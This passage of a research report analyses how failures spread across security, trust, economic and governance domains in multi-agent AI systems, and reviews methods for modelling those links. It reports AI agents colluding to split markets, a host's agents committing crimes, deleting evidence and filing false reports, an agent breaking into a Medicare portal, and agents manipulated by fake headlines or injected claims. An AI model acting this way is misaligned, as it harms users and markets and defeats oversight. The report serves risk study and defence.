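The failures in this game were wrong answers to puzzles, and the agents could not leave the team, so the experiment supports only part of the breach model. It also shows that suspicion can do harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reduced its checks, did worst in every scenario with failures. Nearly all its eliminations came from a rule that removed an agent at random when nobody submitted a password.

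### The main links and their evidence

The table lists this link and seven others. "Observed" means the link has appeared outside a laboratory, "experiment" means researchers changed the first step and measured the second, and "argued" means the case for it rests on reasoning.

| Link | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security to trust | Buyers avoid honest sellers after a breach | Experiment, with wrong answers in place of a breach |
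| Governance to economics | Sellers' agents divide up a market because nobody penalises them | Experiment |
| Governance to security | A marketplace operator lets its own agents steal | Experiment, with scripted cheating |
| Security to economics | A fake headline makes many agents sell at once | Observed for earlier hoaxes; simulated for AI agents |
| Economics to security | A firm drops safety checks to keep up with rivals | Argued |
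| Trust to economics | Fake ratings win contracts for a bad seller | Suspicious ratings observed; resulting losses argued |
| Trust to governance | People avoid a system they distrust or challenge it in court | Observed for automated government decisions; argued for AI agents |
| Security to governance | A breach prompts plans for new rules | Observed |

### Enforced rules and collusion

Changing how rules are enforced can change how much agents collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, a companion to the *Institutional AI* proposal. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. Two language-model agents ran rival firms that could both sell the same two products. They could collude by taking one product each.

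The study set out to replicate an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which firms could earn more by dividing the market than by competing. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the price of each product was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit produced. If the firms compete over both products, each price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

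Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes, with 90 runs each. With no rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. With a ban written into the agents' prompts, 44% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share fell to 6% when a program enforced published rules through warnings, fines and suspensions. The pattern held for all six pairings of models, and pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

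The agents kept testing the rules. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings. The result therefore depends on penalties that the program applied, and rules alone might achieve less.

A weakness of the experiment is that the program and the study both treated concentrated markets and specialised firms as signs of collusion. An agent could avoid fines by spreading its output over both products, whatever happened to prices. Profits fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that. The markets also had only two firms. The experiment establishes a link from governance to market structure, but not how much buyers would gain.

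### When the enforcer cheats

Penalties work less well on an agent whose instructions give it little reason to avoid them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all running a Grok model. The agents could work, vote and talk, but also steal, punch, intimidate others and burn down buildings.

When the software blocked every crime before it took effect, agents attempted 124 crimes across eight runs and none succeeded. Punishing crimes afterwards was less effective. In one study, a single agent committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties, typically offending again within one simulated hour. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. The fines in the Cournot markets, by contrast, applied to agents whose aim was profit.

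Other agents committed 28 crimes when reports might be proven and 11 when proof was certain, possibly because the risk of punishment was greater. But their prompts also described the two systems differently, so the wording could explain some of the change.

The last study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's platform. In some runs, that host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against others. Its agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints from agents but upheld all 55 of its own false reports, punishing an innocent agent each time. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same tactics produced no crimes and no false convictions.

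Victims reported more crimes to a dishonest host, although the researchers had expected them to stop reporting. Complaints from the other two organisations' agents rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, while crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents. The governance failure therefore caused a security failure without any visible loss of trust.

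This null result may be partly due to the prompts, in which even agents under the cheating host read that the record would prove any crime they reported. If agents do fail to notice bad governance, however, they will keep using a corrupt marketplace and taking losses. In Akerlof's model, the spiral of departing sellers begins only when buyers notice that something is wrong.

The study used one model family and five runs per condition in its last part, and two of its authors designed the shared-record protocol that performed best. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, so selective reporting is less of a concern.

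### From a fake headline to a market crash

Security failures can also harm people who never deal with the deceived agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed research on trading agents and found that studies of attacks usually measured harm only to the attacked agent, or at most to others in the same system. One earlier simulation by Ross and colleagues did follow the effects into a market, where traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together.

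Wang and Saxena also measured such effects themselves. They gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and a fake headline about a regulator's investigation. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, and each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares. The researchers then built a simulated market whose agents traded according to these decisions.

The headline lowered the price by 0.1% in a market without agents. The table shows how often it caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) when the agents followed the decisions of DeepSeek's model.

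| Number of agents | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

Each agent reconsidered its position every four minutes and sold all its shares in one order. The sales arrived faster than other traders could absorb them. The attacker only needed to publish one false story and did not have to control any of the agents.

Some safeguards limited the damage, but one made it worse. With 400 agents, the average fall was about 9.6%, but a rule that froze new orders after a sharp drop reduced it to 1.1%. The rule worked because it took effect without waiting for a model's output. Requiring a second source for the headline eliminated the agents' effect. But a rule that sold an agent's shares once it had lost 3% turned 400 of 450 tested shocks into price collapses of more than 50%, because each round of sales triggered more. Kohli's simulated investment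 advisers also did most of their market-wide damage through automatic selling.

Hoaxes have moved real markets before, as when a fake press release in 2000 cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. How much language-model agents contribute is less certain, because the simulation had one asset and few kinds of trader. When agents acted on separate schedules instead of a common four-minute cycle, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%.

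### Competition, fake ratings and bad contracts

The claim that competition weakens security rests mainly on incentives. A firm that checks its information may trade more slowly than a rival that doesn't, and Wang and Saxena attribute trading agents' use of unverified data to designs that put speed first. None of the 15 designs they reviewed included a way to stop trading without waiting for a model's answer. The omission is consistent with competitive pressure, but these were academic designs and may have been built to study other things.

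The simulation suggests that safety limits need not reduce normal trading much. One set of limits cut trading by agents based on Gemini from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1% in a calm hour, partly because it stopped them from buying more shares. A higher cap on holdings restored their normal trading with almost no loss of protection. Regulation can reduce the remaining pressure to drop safety controls. US brokers already have to block orders above preset limits, so they can't gain an advantage over law-abiding rivals by dropping that control.

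There is better evidence that ratings are faked than that fake ratings lead to bad contracts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found many suspicious ratings but did not establish that they led buyers to worse sellers, though they easily could. Suppose 95% of all sellers are honest, but fraudulent sellers buy enough ratings to take four of the top ten places. An agent that picks at random from the top ten then has a 60% chance of finding an honest seller, compared with 95% if it picks at random from all sellers.

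A bad contract can also result from misplaced trust during a negotiation. A second survey titled *SoK*, on agents in commerce, argues that language-model agents may be vulnerable to persuasion and to anchoring, where an opening offer influences the final price. Researchers could test the effect of ratings by giving the same orders to two groups of buyers' agents, hiding suspicious ratings from one group, and comparing what the sellers deliver.

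### From lost trust to exit or new rules

Darius and colleagues describe a longer chain of failures in a scenario where public authorities use agents to assess welfare applications and detect fraud, while citizens use agents to claim benefits. The scenario has six stages, and they support several of them with evidence from SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence from SyRI |
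|---|---|---|
| Local assessment | An agent marks an applicant as high risk, using data such as an address that can stand in for ethnicity or poverty | It used data such as place of residence and household size |
| Spread | Other agencies receive the label without the evidence behind it | Risk reports could go to tax and employment authorities |
| Consensus | Agents with similar data agree, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation | Authorities often used similar data and scoring methods |
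| Misallocation | Inspectors concentrate on people with the label | The government used it only in poor neighbourhoods |
| Marginalisation | People apply for less help, and the system concludes that they need less | None specific to this step |
| Loss of trust | People see the system as arbitrary and avoid public institutions | Affected people described feeling powerless |

The fourth stage can make a wrong label look correct. Suppose 5% of claims contain an error in each of two neighbourhoods. If inspectors check 800 claims in the first and 200 in the second, they find 40 errors in the first and 10 in the second. An agent that compares only these totals would conclude that the first neighbourhood is four times as risky and send even more inspectors there.

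The scenario also shows how people can leave a system without anyone recognising it as a failure. A marketplace's operators notice when customers go elsewhere, but a welfare agency may assume that people who stop applying no longer need help. The agency might then cut its budget, giving people another reason to distrust it.

Darius and colleagues also cite Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that a Royal Commission called a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Public trust in the responsible institutions fell sharply. Both cases show that automated decisions can damage trust in government, but neither involved a network of AI agents. The idea that agents would confirm one another's mistakes is still an argument rather than an observed result.

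A breach can also bring a political response. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not find out until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay may have contributed to the reaction as much as the breach did. The security failure led to plans for new rules, but the case does not show a multi-agent cascade, because people took every step after the breach.

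Moltbook is weaker evidence. Its unprotected posts and the prompt injections attempted there show that the site was exposed to attack, but they don't show whether users lost trust or left.

### Feedback loops and cascades

Links can form loops, so an improvement in one domain may create a new weakness in another. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, connect trust, risk and liability in both directions:

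- **Trust and risk:** people trust agents less when more is at stake, and greater trust reduces spending on risk management.
- **Risk and liability:** harm triggers the procedures that hold someone responsible, and the prospect of liability encourages people to manage risks.
- **Liability and trust:** clear responsibility makes agents easier to trust, and greater trust reduces reliance on formal accountability.

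The effect of trust on precautions is the most ambiguous. Chen's agents saved money when they stopped checking a reliable partner, but a buyer that stops checking gives an attacker more time to exploit a compromised seller. Whether trust lowers the total cost depends on how often sellers get worse and how quickly buyers find out. Mo and colleagues have not measured how strong these connections are between agents. They base several of them on research about people and illustrate the framework with a hypothetical agent that makes phone calls.

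*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes how threats spread. It divides agent systems into three layers, covering an agent's reasoning, its communication with others, and its economic activity. It also distinguishes three directions in which a failure can move.

| Cascade | How it spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Between layers | A travel agent drifts from its budget, accepts a hotel's false claim that its user is a VIP, and makes an expensive booking |
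| Horizontal | Between agents | A respected research agent passes invented citations to its colleagues |
| Temporal | Through memory | An agent uses one emergency booking to justify premium bookings for years |

A single incident can combine all three. If the travel agent stores the false VIP status and shares it with other booking agents, one deception affects several agents immediately and further purchases later. A vertical cascade is the most likely to cross domains, because it turns a manipulated belief into a financial loss. A horizontal cascade may stay within the security domain, for example when an infection spreads without causing anyone to lose money.

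Vertical cascades can also be stopped at several points. Suppose a misleading website changes an agent's goal in 30% of visits, the changed goal leads the agent to accept a false claim 30% of the time, and the false claim leads to an unauthorised purchase 30% of the time. The whole sequence then occurs in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of visits. A spending limit that blocked two-thirds of those purchases would cut this to 0.9%, even if the agent remained just as easy to mislead. That would still be 9,000 unauthorised purchases per million visits.

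These probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Yang and colleagues support their categories with examples and earlier demonstrations of individual attacks, but they acknowledge that models of how likely and how harmful cascades are remain underdeveloped.

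## Methods for modelling and measuring interdependencies

To calculate how far a cascade is likely to spread, a researcher needs to know how strongly each domain affects the others. Several established methods can combine that information, but they need different data, and some cannot represent feedback.

### A matrix of links

The simplest method describes each domain by one quantity and each link by one number. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it from the economist Wassily Leontief's model of industries that buy from each other. They applied it to systems that depend on one another, such as a power station that needs water and water pumps that need power.

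To use it for an agent marketplace, an analyst first has to choose a measure for each domain. Security could be measured by the share of sellers' agents that an attacker controls, and trust by the share of worthwhile orders that buyers' agents refuse. Economics could be measured by the share of fee income that the marketplace loses, and governance by the share of reported abuses that nobody investigates. The table links these measures in a loop, and the strengths of the links are purely illustrative.

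| Link | Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Security to trust | 0.5 | If attackers control another 10% of sellers' agents, buyers refuse another 5% of orders |
| Trust to economics | 0.4 | If buyers refuse another 10% of orders, the marketplace loses another 4% of its fees |
| Economics to governance | 0.3 | If the marketplace loses another 10% of its fees, it cuts staff and leaves another 3% of reports uninvestigated |
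| Governance to security | 0.5 | If another 10% of reports go uninvestigated, attackers take over another 5% of sellers' agents |

The analyst enters the strengths in a matrix A, with a row for each affected domain and a column for each cause. Let s be the list of initial shocks and x the list of total effects. Each domain's total is its own shock plus whatever reaches it from the others:

x = Ax + s, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹s

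I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The formula adds up every round of knock-on effects, s + As + A²s + …

If attackers take over 10% of the sellers' agents, we can treat this as a shock of 1 to security. It adds 0.5 to trust failures, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to economic failures and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to governance failures. Half of the 0.06 returns to security, so the first trip round the loop adds 0.03. Each later trip adds 3% of what the previous one added, which brings the total for security to 1 / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03. If every link had a strength of 0.9, the first trip would return 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 of the shock, and the total would be about 2.91.

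| Domain | Total effect with links of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 | Total effect with four links of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.03 | 2.91 |
| Trust | 0.52 | 2.62 |
| Economics | 0.21 | 2.36 |
| Governance | 0.06 | 2.12 |

In the marketplace, attackers would end up with 10.3% of the sellers' agents in one case and 29.1% in the other. The coefficients are not based on data, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

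The total is finite only if the effects shrink from one trip to the next. For a single loop of positive links, the product of the strengths must be below 1. With several loops, every eigenvalue of A must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. A simpler condition, sufficient but not necessary, is that the strengths of the links leading out of each domain add up to less than 1. Analysts have to check separately that the total is finite, because the formula can return a number even when it isn't. For a loop of four links of strength 1.1, the formula gives −2.15, although the actual series grows without limit.

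Near that limit, small errors in the link strengths change the result greatly. The total for security is 2.09 if the true strengths are 0.85 instead of 0.9, and 5.39 if they are 0.95. Measuring each link to within 0.05 is therefore not enough to tell whether the loop roughly doubles the damage or quintuples it.

The matrix also assumes that doubling a shock doubles its effect. But in the breach model from the previous section, buyers keep ordering until attackers hold just over 5% of the honest agents and then stop, so no single coefficient can describe both sides of that threshold.

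### Graphs of which agents depend on which

A firm that wants to know which of its agents a failure will reach needs more detail than four domains provide. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a dependency graph for financial firms. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from each agent to any other that uses its output. An agent's ancestors are all the agents whose output reaches it, directly or through others.

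Each agent starts with an inherent risk score R, which depends on the harm it could do, its autonomy and its tools. The graph then adds penalties for trouble upstream:

Rⱼᶜ = Rⱼ + β_F · |{vᵢ ∈ 𝒜(vⱼ) : Statusᵢ = Failed}| + β_B · |{vᵢ ∈ 𝒜(vⱼ) : Statusᵢ = Blocked}|

𝒜(vⱼ) is the set of agent j's ancestors, and the vertical bars give the number of them that have failed a behavioural test or are blocked. The penalty is β_F = 15 for each failed ancestor and β_B = 5 for each blocked one. A separate rule blocks any agent with a failed ancestor, whatever its score.

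The paper's example has 17 agents. Agent AG-10 sends an alert when trading exceeds a limit. It scores 7 out of 10 for potential harm, 3 out of 5 for autonomy and 9.5 for tools, so its inherent risk is 0.6 × (7 × 3) + 0.4 × 9.5 = 16.40. It relies on AG-05, which monitors trading positions and in turn relies on AG-01, which executes trades. When AG-01 fails, the rule blocks AG-05, and AG-10 has one failed and one blocked ancestor:

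16.40 + 15 + 5 = 36.40

That is more than AG-01's own score, which stays at 35.20 because AG-01 has no ancestors. AG-15, which only formats reports, rises from 4.80 to 29.80 and overtakes a healthy agent that reports the firm's capital. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj intend the score to measure how deeply an agent is embedded in the cascade, but a manager who used it to decide what to fix first might choose the wrong agent.

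The fixed penalties are part of the problem. A failed ancestor adds 15 points whether an agent copies that ancestor's output into every decision or consults it once a year. If a developer split AG-05's job between two agents working in sequence, AG-10 would gain another blocked ancestor and 5 more points, although the danger might be the same. The paper gives no data to support either penalty.

The score also leaves out the harm that blocking can cause. When the trading agent fails, the rule switches off the agent that warns of excessive trading, perhaps when the firm most needs a warning. A firm could keep such an agent running with a second source of data, but the rule makes no exception for agents that have a working alternative source.

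The graph cannot contain cycles, but the paper acknowledges that real systems often do. For example, two agents that bargain over a chair are each upstream of the other. The paper handles such loops by making a separate copy of each looping agent for every round, up to a fixed maximum. This suits a critic that reviews a draft three times, but a market has no preset last round. The copies also distort the score. If an agent failed in the first of ten rounds and the formula counted every copy, that one failure could add 60 points: 15 for the failure itself and 5 for each of the nine blocked copies.

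In the paper's simulation, the failure of AG-01 blocked six agents and left ten running. This outcome was certain in advance, because a proof shows that the rule always blocks exactly those descendants of the failed agent that pass their own tests. The researchers also introduced abnormal reasoning directly into the six blocked agents, so the simulation assumed that the failure would spread and provides no evidence about how often real failures do.

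The graph is still useful for finding routes a failure could take. A firm can draw its own part of the graph from configuration files, but in an ecosystem no one has a complete list of connections, and an attack can create new ones.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network replaces the fixed penalties with probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review this tool, among others, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They divide risk modelling into two tasks: tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and severe that harm is. They find that most published work on AI does these tasks separately, and that attempts to quantify risk tend to overlook how the probability of one event depends on another.

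Suppose a weak registry makes a Sybil attack more likely, and such an attack makes bad orders more likely. The network has an arrow for each influence, and the analyst supplies illustrative probabilities.

| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The registry is weak | None | 20% |
| Sybil attack | Weak registry | 50% |
| Sybil attack | Strict registry | 5% |
| Bad order | Attack | 30% |
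| Bad order | No attack | 4% |

The probability of an attack is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. The probability of a bad order is therefore 0.14 × 0.3 + 0.86 × 0.04 = 7.6%.

An investigator can also reason backwards from a bad order to its likely causes. Attacks account for 4.2 of those 7.6 percentage points, so a bad order raises the probability that an attack occurred from 14% to 55%. It also raises the probability that the registry is weak from 20% to 45%. A regulator can use the same model to estimate the benefit of a remedy. If every registry were strict, the probability of a bad order would be 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 5.3%, about 30% lower than the current 7.6%.

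That last figure holds only if the arrows point from cause to effect. The same frequencies would fit a network with both arrows reversed, in which bad orders led to attacks and attacks led to weak registries. In that case, strict registries would prevent neither attacks nor bad orders. Passive observation cannot distinguish these two networks, so a researcher has to change the registry or have independent evidence about what came first.

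Other assumptions are easier to check. The network has no arrow directly from the registry to the order, so among marketplaces without an attack, bad orders should be equally common whether the registry is weak or strict. If they aren't, the network is missing a link or a shared cause, such as a careless operator who runs a weak registry and also handles complaints badly.

The method becomes impractical when an event has many causes. With ten yes-or-no causes, an analyst who made no simplifying assumptions would need 1,024 probabilities for that event, one for each combination of causes, and most of those combinations may never have occurred.

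### Copulas

An insurer may know that two kinds of loss tend to coincide without knowing why. It can still model them together using a copula, a function that joins the separate probability distributions of two or more quantities into a joint one. The insurer supplies the distribution of each loss and a measure of how closely the losses move together, then calculates how often both will be extreme. A copula can therefore show how dependence affects the worst cases, whereas the earlier formula for correlated forecasts gave its effect on an average.

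For example, suppose a marketplace has very high fraud losses in one month out of twenty, and very high losses from pricing errors equally often. The two coincide in 0.25% of months if they are independent and in 5% if they always occur together. A Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the joint normal distribution, gives 1.2% for a correlation of 0.5. An insurer using this model should expect a double loss about five times as often as if the losses were independent.

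This result is the same whether fraud causes pricing errors, pricing errors attract fraud, or a single faulty model causes both. It can help set an insurance premium, but the marketplace can't use it to work out which problem to fix.

Joint extremes are also rare. At a probability of 1.2% a month, five years of monthly records from a marketplace would contain fewer than one double loss on average, with roughly an even chance of containing none. Under a Gaussian copula, the most extreme losses are almost independent, whereas other copulas with the same correlation allow them to cluster. The choice of copula therefore matters most for the kind of month with the least data.

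### Why feedback needs a model that unfolds over time

A Bayesian network has no place for a loop, because it has to calculate the probability of a cause before that of its effect. The usual solution is to give each variable a date. Security in March affects trust in April, trust in April affects sales in May, and falling sales may weaken security by July. Every arrow points forward in time, so no loop remains. The result is a dynamic Bayesian network, and the same approach turns the matrix into a rule for moving from one month to the next:

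xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + sₜ₊₁

With four links of 0.9 that each take a month, the initial shock returns to security after four months. By the end of a year, the effects on security add up to 2.37, or 81% of the final 2.91. If the marketplace cut the link from governance to security in the fifth month, the total would stop at 1.66. The original formula gives only the final sum, so it doesn't show this opportunity to intervene.

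Timing matters even more when a link reduces harm. Suppose that, in the loop with weaker links, a breach also leads to stricter rules, and an analyst represents this as a link of −0.4 from security to governance. The formula then gives a total security effect of 0.85, which is less than the original shock. The total is lower because the formula subtracts later improvements from earlier damage, even though tightening a registry in July does not compensate someone whose agent lost money in January.

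A simulation can also let the links themselves change. For example, buyers' agents can stop ordering once losses pass a threshold, attackers can return when buyers relax their checks, and an outbreak can slow as it runs out of agents to infect. This requires many assumptions about how each party behaves and how quickly it reacts. Very different sets of rules can reproduce the same past events, so a good fit to history is only modest evidence that a simulation will predict the next failure.

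### Simulation, red teaming and observation

Researchers can put real agents in a simulated environment instead of guessing their rules of behaviour. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute study, explains how a firm can do this with agents it controls. It recommends four stages, each with more potential for real harm than the last: simplified simulations, realistic tests in an isolated "sandbox", a small pilot with extra supervision, and full deployment with monitoring.

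A simulation needs to include the agents as the firm will deploy them, with their prompts and tools, and the messaging system and safeguards. Because results vary between runs, the researcher runs the simulation many times, then changes one part and compares the outcomes. Slight changes to a prompt can also alter the whole group's behaviour, so Reid and colleagues suggest rewording prompts to check whether a result still holds.

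They also propose a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the researcher chooses a factor of 5, the firm should plan for a failure rate of 10%. This is sensible for moderately rare failures, but not for very common or very rare ones. A simulated rate of 30% would become an impossible 150%, and a rate of zero would stay at zero whatever the factor, even though 300 independent runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

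Red teaming is better for finding rare failures, because the testers create the conditions for them. They might give agents contradictory goals, withhold a fact that one agent needs, disable a tool or insert a malfunctioning agent. They could look for a link between domains by corrupting a registry and checking whether prices change. A successful attack proves that a failure can occur in the tested system, but not how often it will. Developers facing a deadline may prefer not to find such failures, so the toolkit recommends independent testers or rewards for genuine discoveries.

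Observation avoids artificial conditions. A firm can record its agents' actions, messages, memories and response times, then look for failures that occur together. These records are hard to interpret. An agent's explanation of its actions may be plausible but inaccurate. Language models can classify messages much faster than people, but Reid and colleagues advise firms to compare a sample of the models' classifications with human judgements, and to repeat the comparison whenever the system changes meaningfully.

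Their main standard for all these methods is validity, which has several parts. Each one raises a different problem for someone who wants to measure the link from security to trust:

- **Construct validity:** refused orders may reflect high prices instead of distrust.
- **Criterion validity:** refusals in a test may not predict how many customers leave a real marketplace.
- **Content validity:** the test may include stolen payments but omit false reviews.
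- **External validity:** agents may react differently when the money is real and the market lasts for years.
- **Consequential validity:** a marketplace may drop a useful safeguard because a poor test found no link.

No single method does well on all five, so the toolkit advises firms to look for agreement between methods. Agreement is most convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. A simulation and a sandbox test that both use copies of one model could agree because they share a blind spot. Extra supervision during a pilot can also prevent coordination failures that would appear once the supervisors left.

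In an ecosystem, where a firm may have to test with stand-ins for its counterparties' agents, external validity would be weaker.

### What a panel of experts can add

Where measurements are missing, researchers often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

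The specialists assessed 24 risks, each rating the severity only of those they knew about. For multi-agent risks, 109 claimed relevant expertise. The definition of these risks covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures, new security weaknesses and a lack of shared trust. For each risk they rated, specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion.

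The researchers then calculated an average severity by multiplying each severity level by its probability and adding the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's companion chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 has an average severity of 2.55.

A risk with a 45% chance of minor harm, a 55% chance of substantial harm and no chance of anything worse would also score 2.55. The average therefore does not show how likely the extreme outcomes that make cascades worrying are, although the study reports the probability of catastrophe separately.

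Assuming current practices continue, the expert panel gave the highest average severity ratings to dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. These five averages all lay between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. Multi-agent risks were not in this group, nor were they among the five risks that experts most often chose as a top concern. The panel gave every risk on the list at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

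One participant called multi-agent risks "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", which is one reason a ranking might understate them. If interactions between agents make cyberattacks worse, an expert may count the extra damage under cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues chose the comment to represent a view that several experts held, but did not measure how many shared it or how large the effect might be.

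The survey also had no questions about how the risks depend on one another, which makes a large difference to the overall danger. The panel put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 risks under current practices. If each probability were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if all 18 always occurred together and 85% if they were independent. The study includes a warning against calculating any such total from its results.

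Asking about every possible link between 24 risks would have been impractical, because there are 552, counting each direction separately. Four domains have only 12, so a panel could reasonably estimate a range for each link and show how the matrix total changes across those ranges.

But experts' estimates of the links would still be opinions, and agreement among experts cannot establish that a link exists, particularly after they have read each other's answers. Specialists in a risk may also be unusually worried about it, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. A panel is most useful for listing links worth testing, with reasons specific enough to check.

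### Comparing the methods

The results of a method that is easy to fill in may be hard to refute, so the last column of the table describes what would count against each kind of model or finding.

| Method | Data needed | Treatment of feedback | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link matrix | A measured strength for every link | Adds up loops that fade, but ignores timing | Doubling a shock does not double its effects |
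| Dependency graph | A full list of which agents use whose output | Needs a fixed number of rounds | A failure reaches an agent with no path from its source |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities for each combination of causes | Needs a separate copy of each variable for every period | Events that should be independent turn out to be related |
| Copula | A long record of losses that occur together | None | Joint extremes are much more or less common than predicted |
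| Simulation over time | Rules or real agents, starting conditions and delays | Represents it directly | Predictions fail for events that the modeller did not use |
| Red teaming | A test system that the testers may damage | Can reveal it if the exercise lasts long enough | Other testers cannot reproduce the failure |
| Observation | Compatible records from several firms | Records it, but cannot easily separate cause from effect | The supposed cause changes and the effect does not |
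| Expert panel | Time from people with relevant experience | Only if the questions cover it | Outcomes repeatedly contradict the forecasts |

The composite score in the dependency graph is harder to test than the graph itself. A score of 36.40 does not correspond to any probability or amount of damage, so no event could show that it should have been 30. By contrast, events could disprove a claim that 5% of buyers' orders will stop after a breach.

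These methods work best in combination. Researchers can use dependency graphs or expert panels to identify possible links, experiments to estimate the strength of each link, and dynamic models to project the combined effects of several measured links.

### A study that could estimate one link

The link from security to trust is a good place to start, because a sandbox experiment could measure it without harming real customers. Researchers would set up many small marketplaces, each with buyers' and sellers' agents from several developers. In a random half of the marketplaces, an attacker would take over 10% of the sellers' agents. The researchers would then measure the share of worthwhile orders that buyers' agents refused to place with honest sellers. If this refusal rate were 5 percentage points higher in the breached marketplaces, the link would have a strength of 5/10 = 0.5.

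The sample size depends on the number of marketplaces, because buyers in the same marketplace share ratings and influence one another. Suppose refusal rates in otherwise identical marketplaces typically differ from their average by 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 63

marketplaces in each half, or 126 in total. One giant marketplace with 100,000 agents would not be a substitute, since it would provide only a single observation.

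The researchers could also announce a breach in half the marketplaces of each group, whether or not one had taken place. This would separate two reasons agents might distrust honest sellers: they had lost money, or they had read about a breach. Testing whether an announcement changes the effect of a real breach by 5 points would take about four times as many marketplaces.

Further runs with 2%, 5% and 20% of sellers' agents under attack would show whether refusals rise in proportion to the share attacked. A sudden jump in refusals would support the threshold in the breach model and mean that a single coefficient can't describe that link.

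Nobody should stage a breach in a live marketplace, but researchers could prepare for a real one by agreeing with several operators to keep compatible records. They should also publish the sandbox estimate in advance. Afterwards, they would compare the change in orders to honest sellers the breach had not directly affected with the change at similar marketplaces that had escaped the attack. This comparison would be the most important test of the estimate, which would fail if those honest sellers kept their orders.
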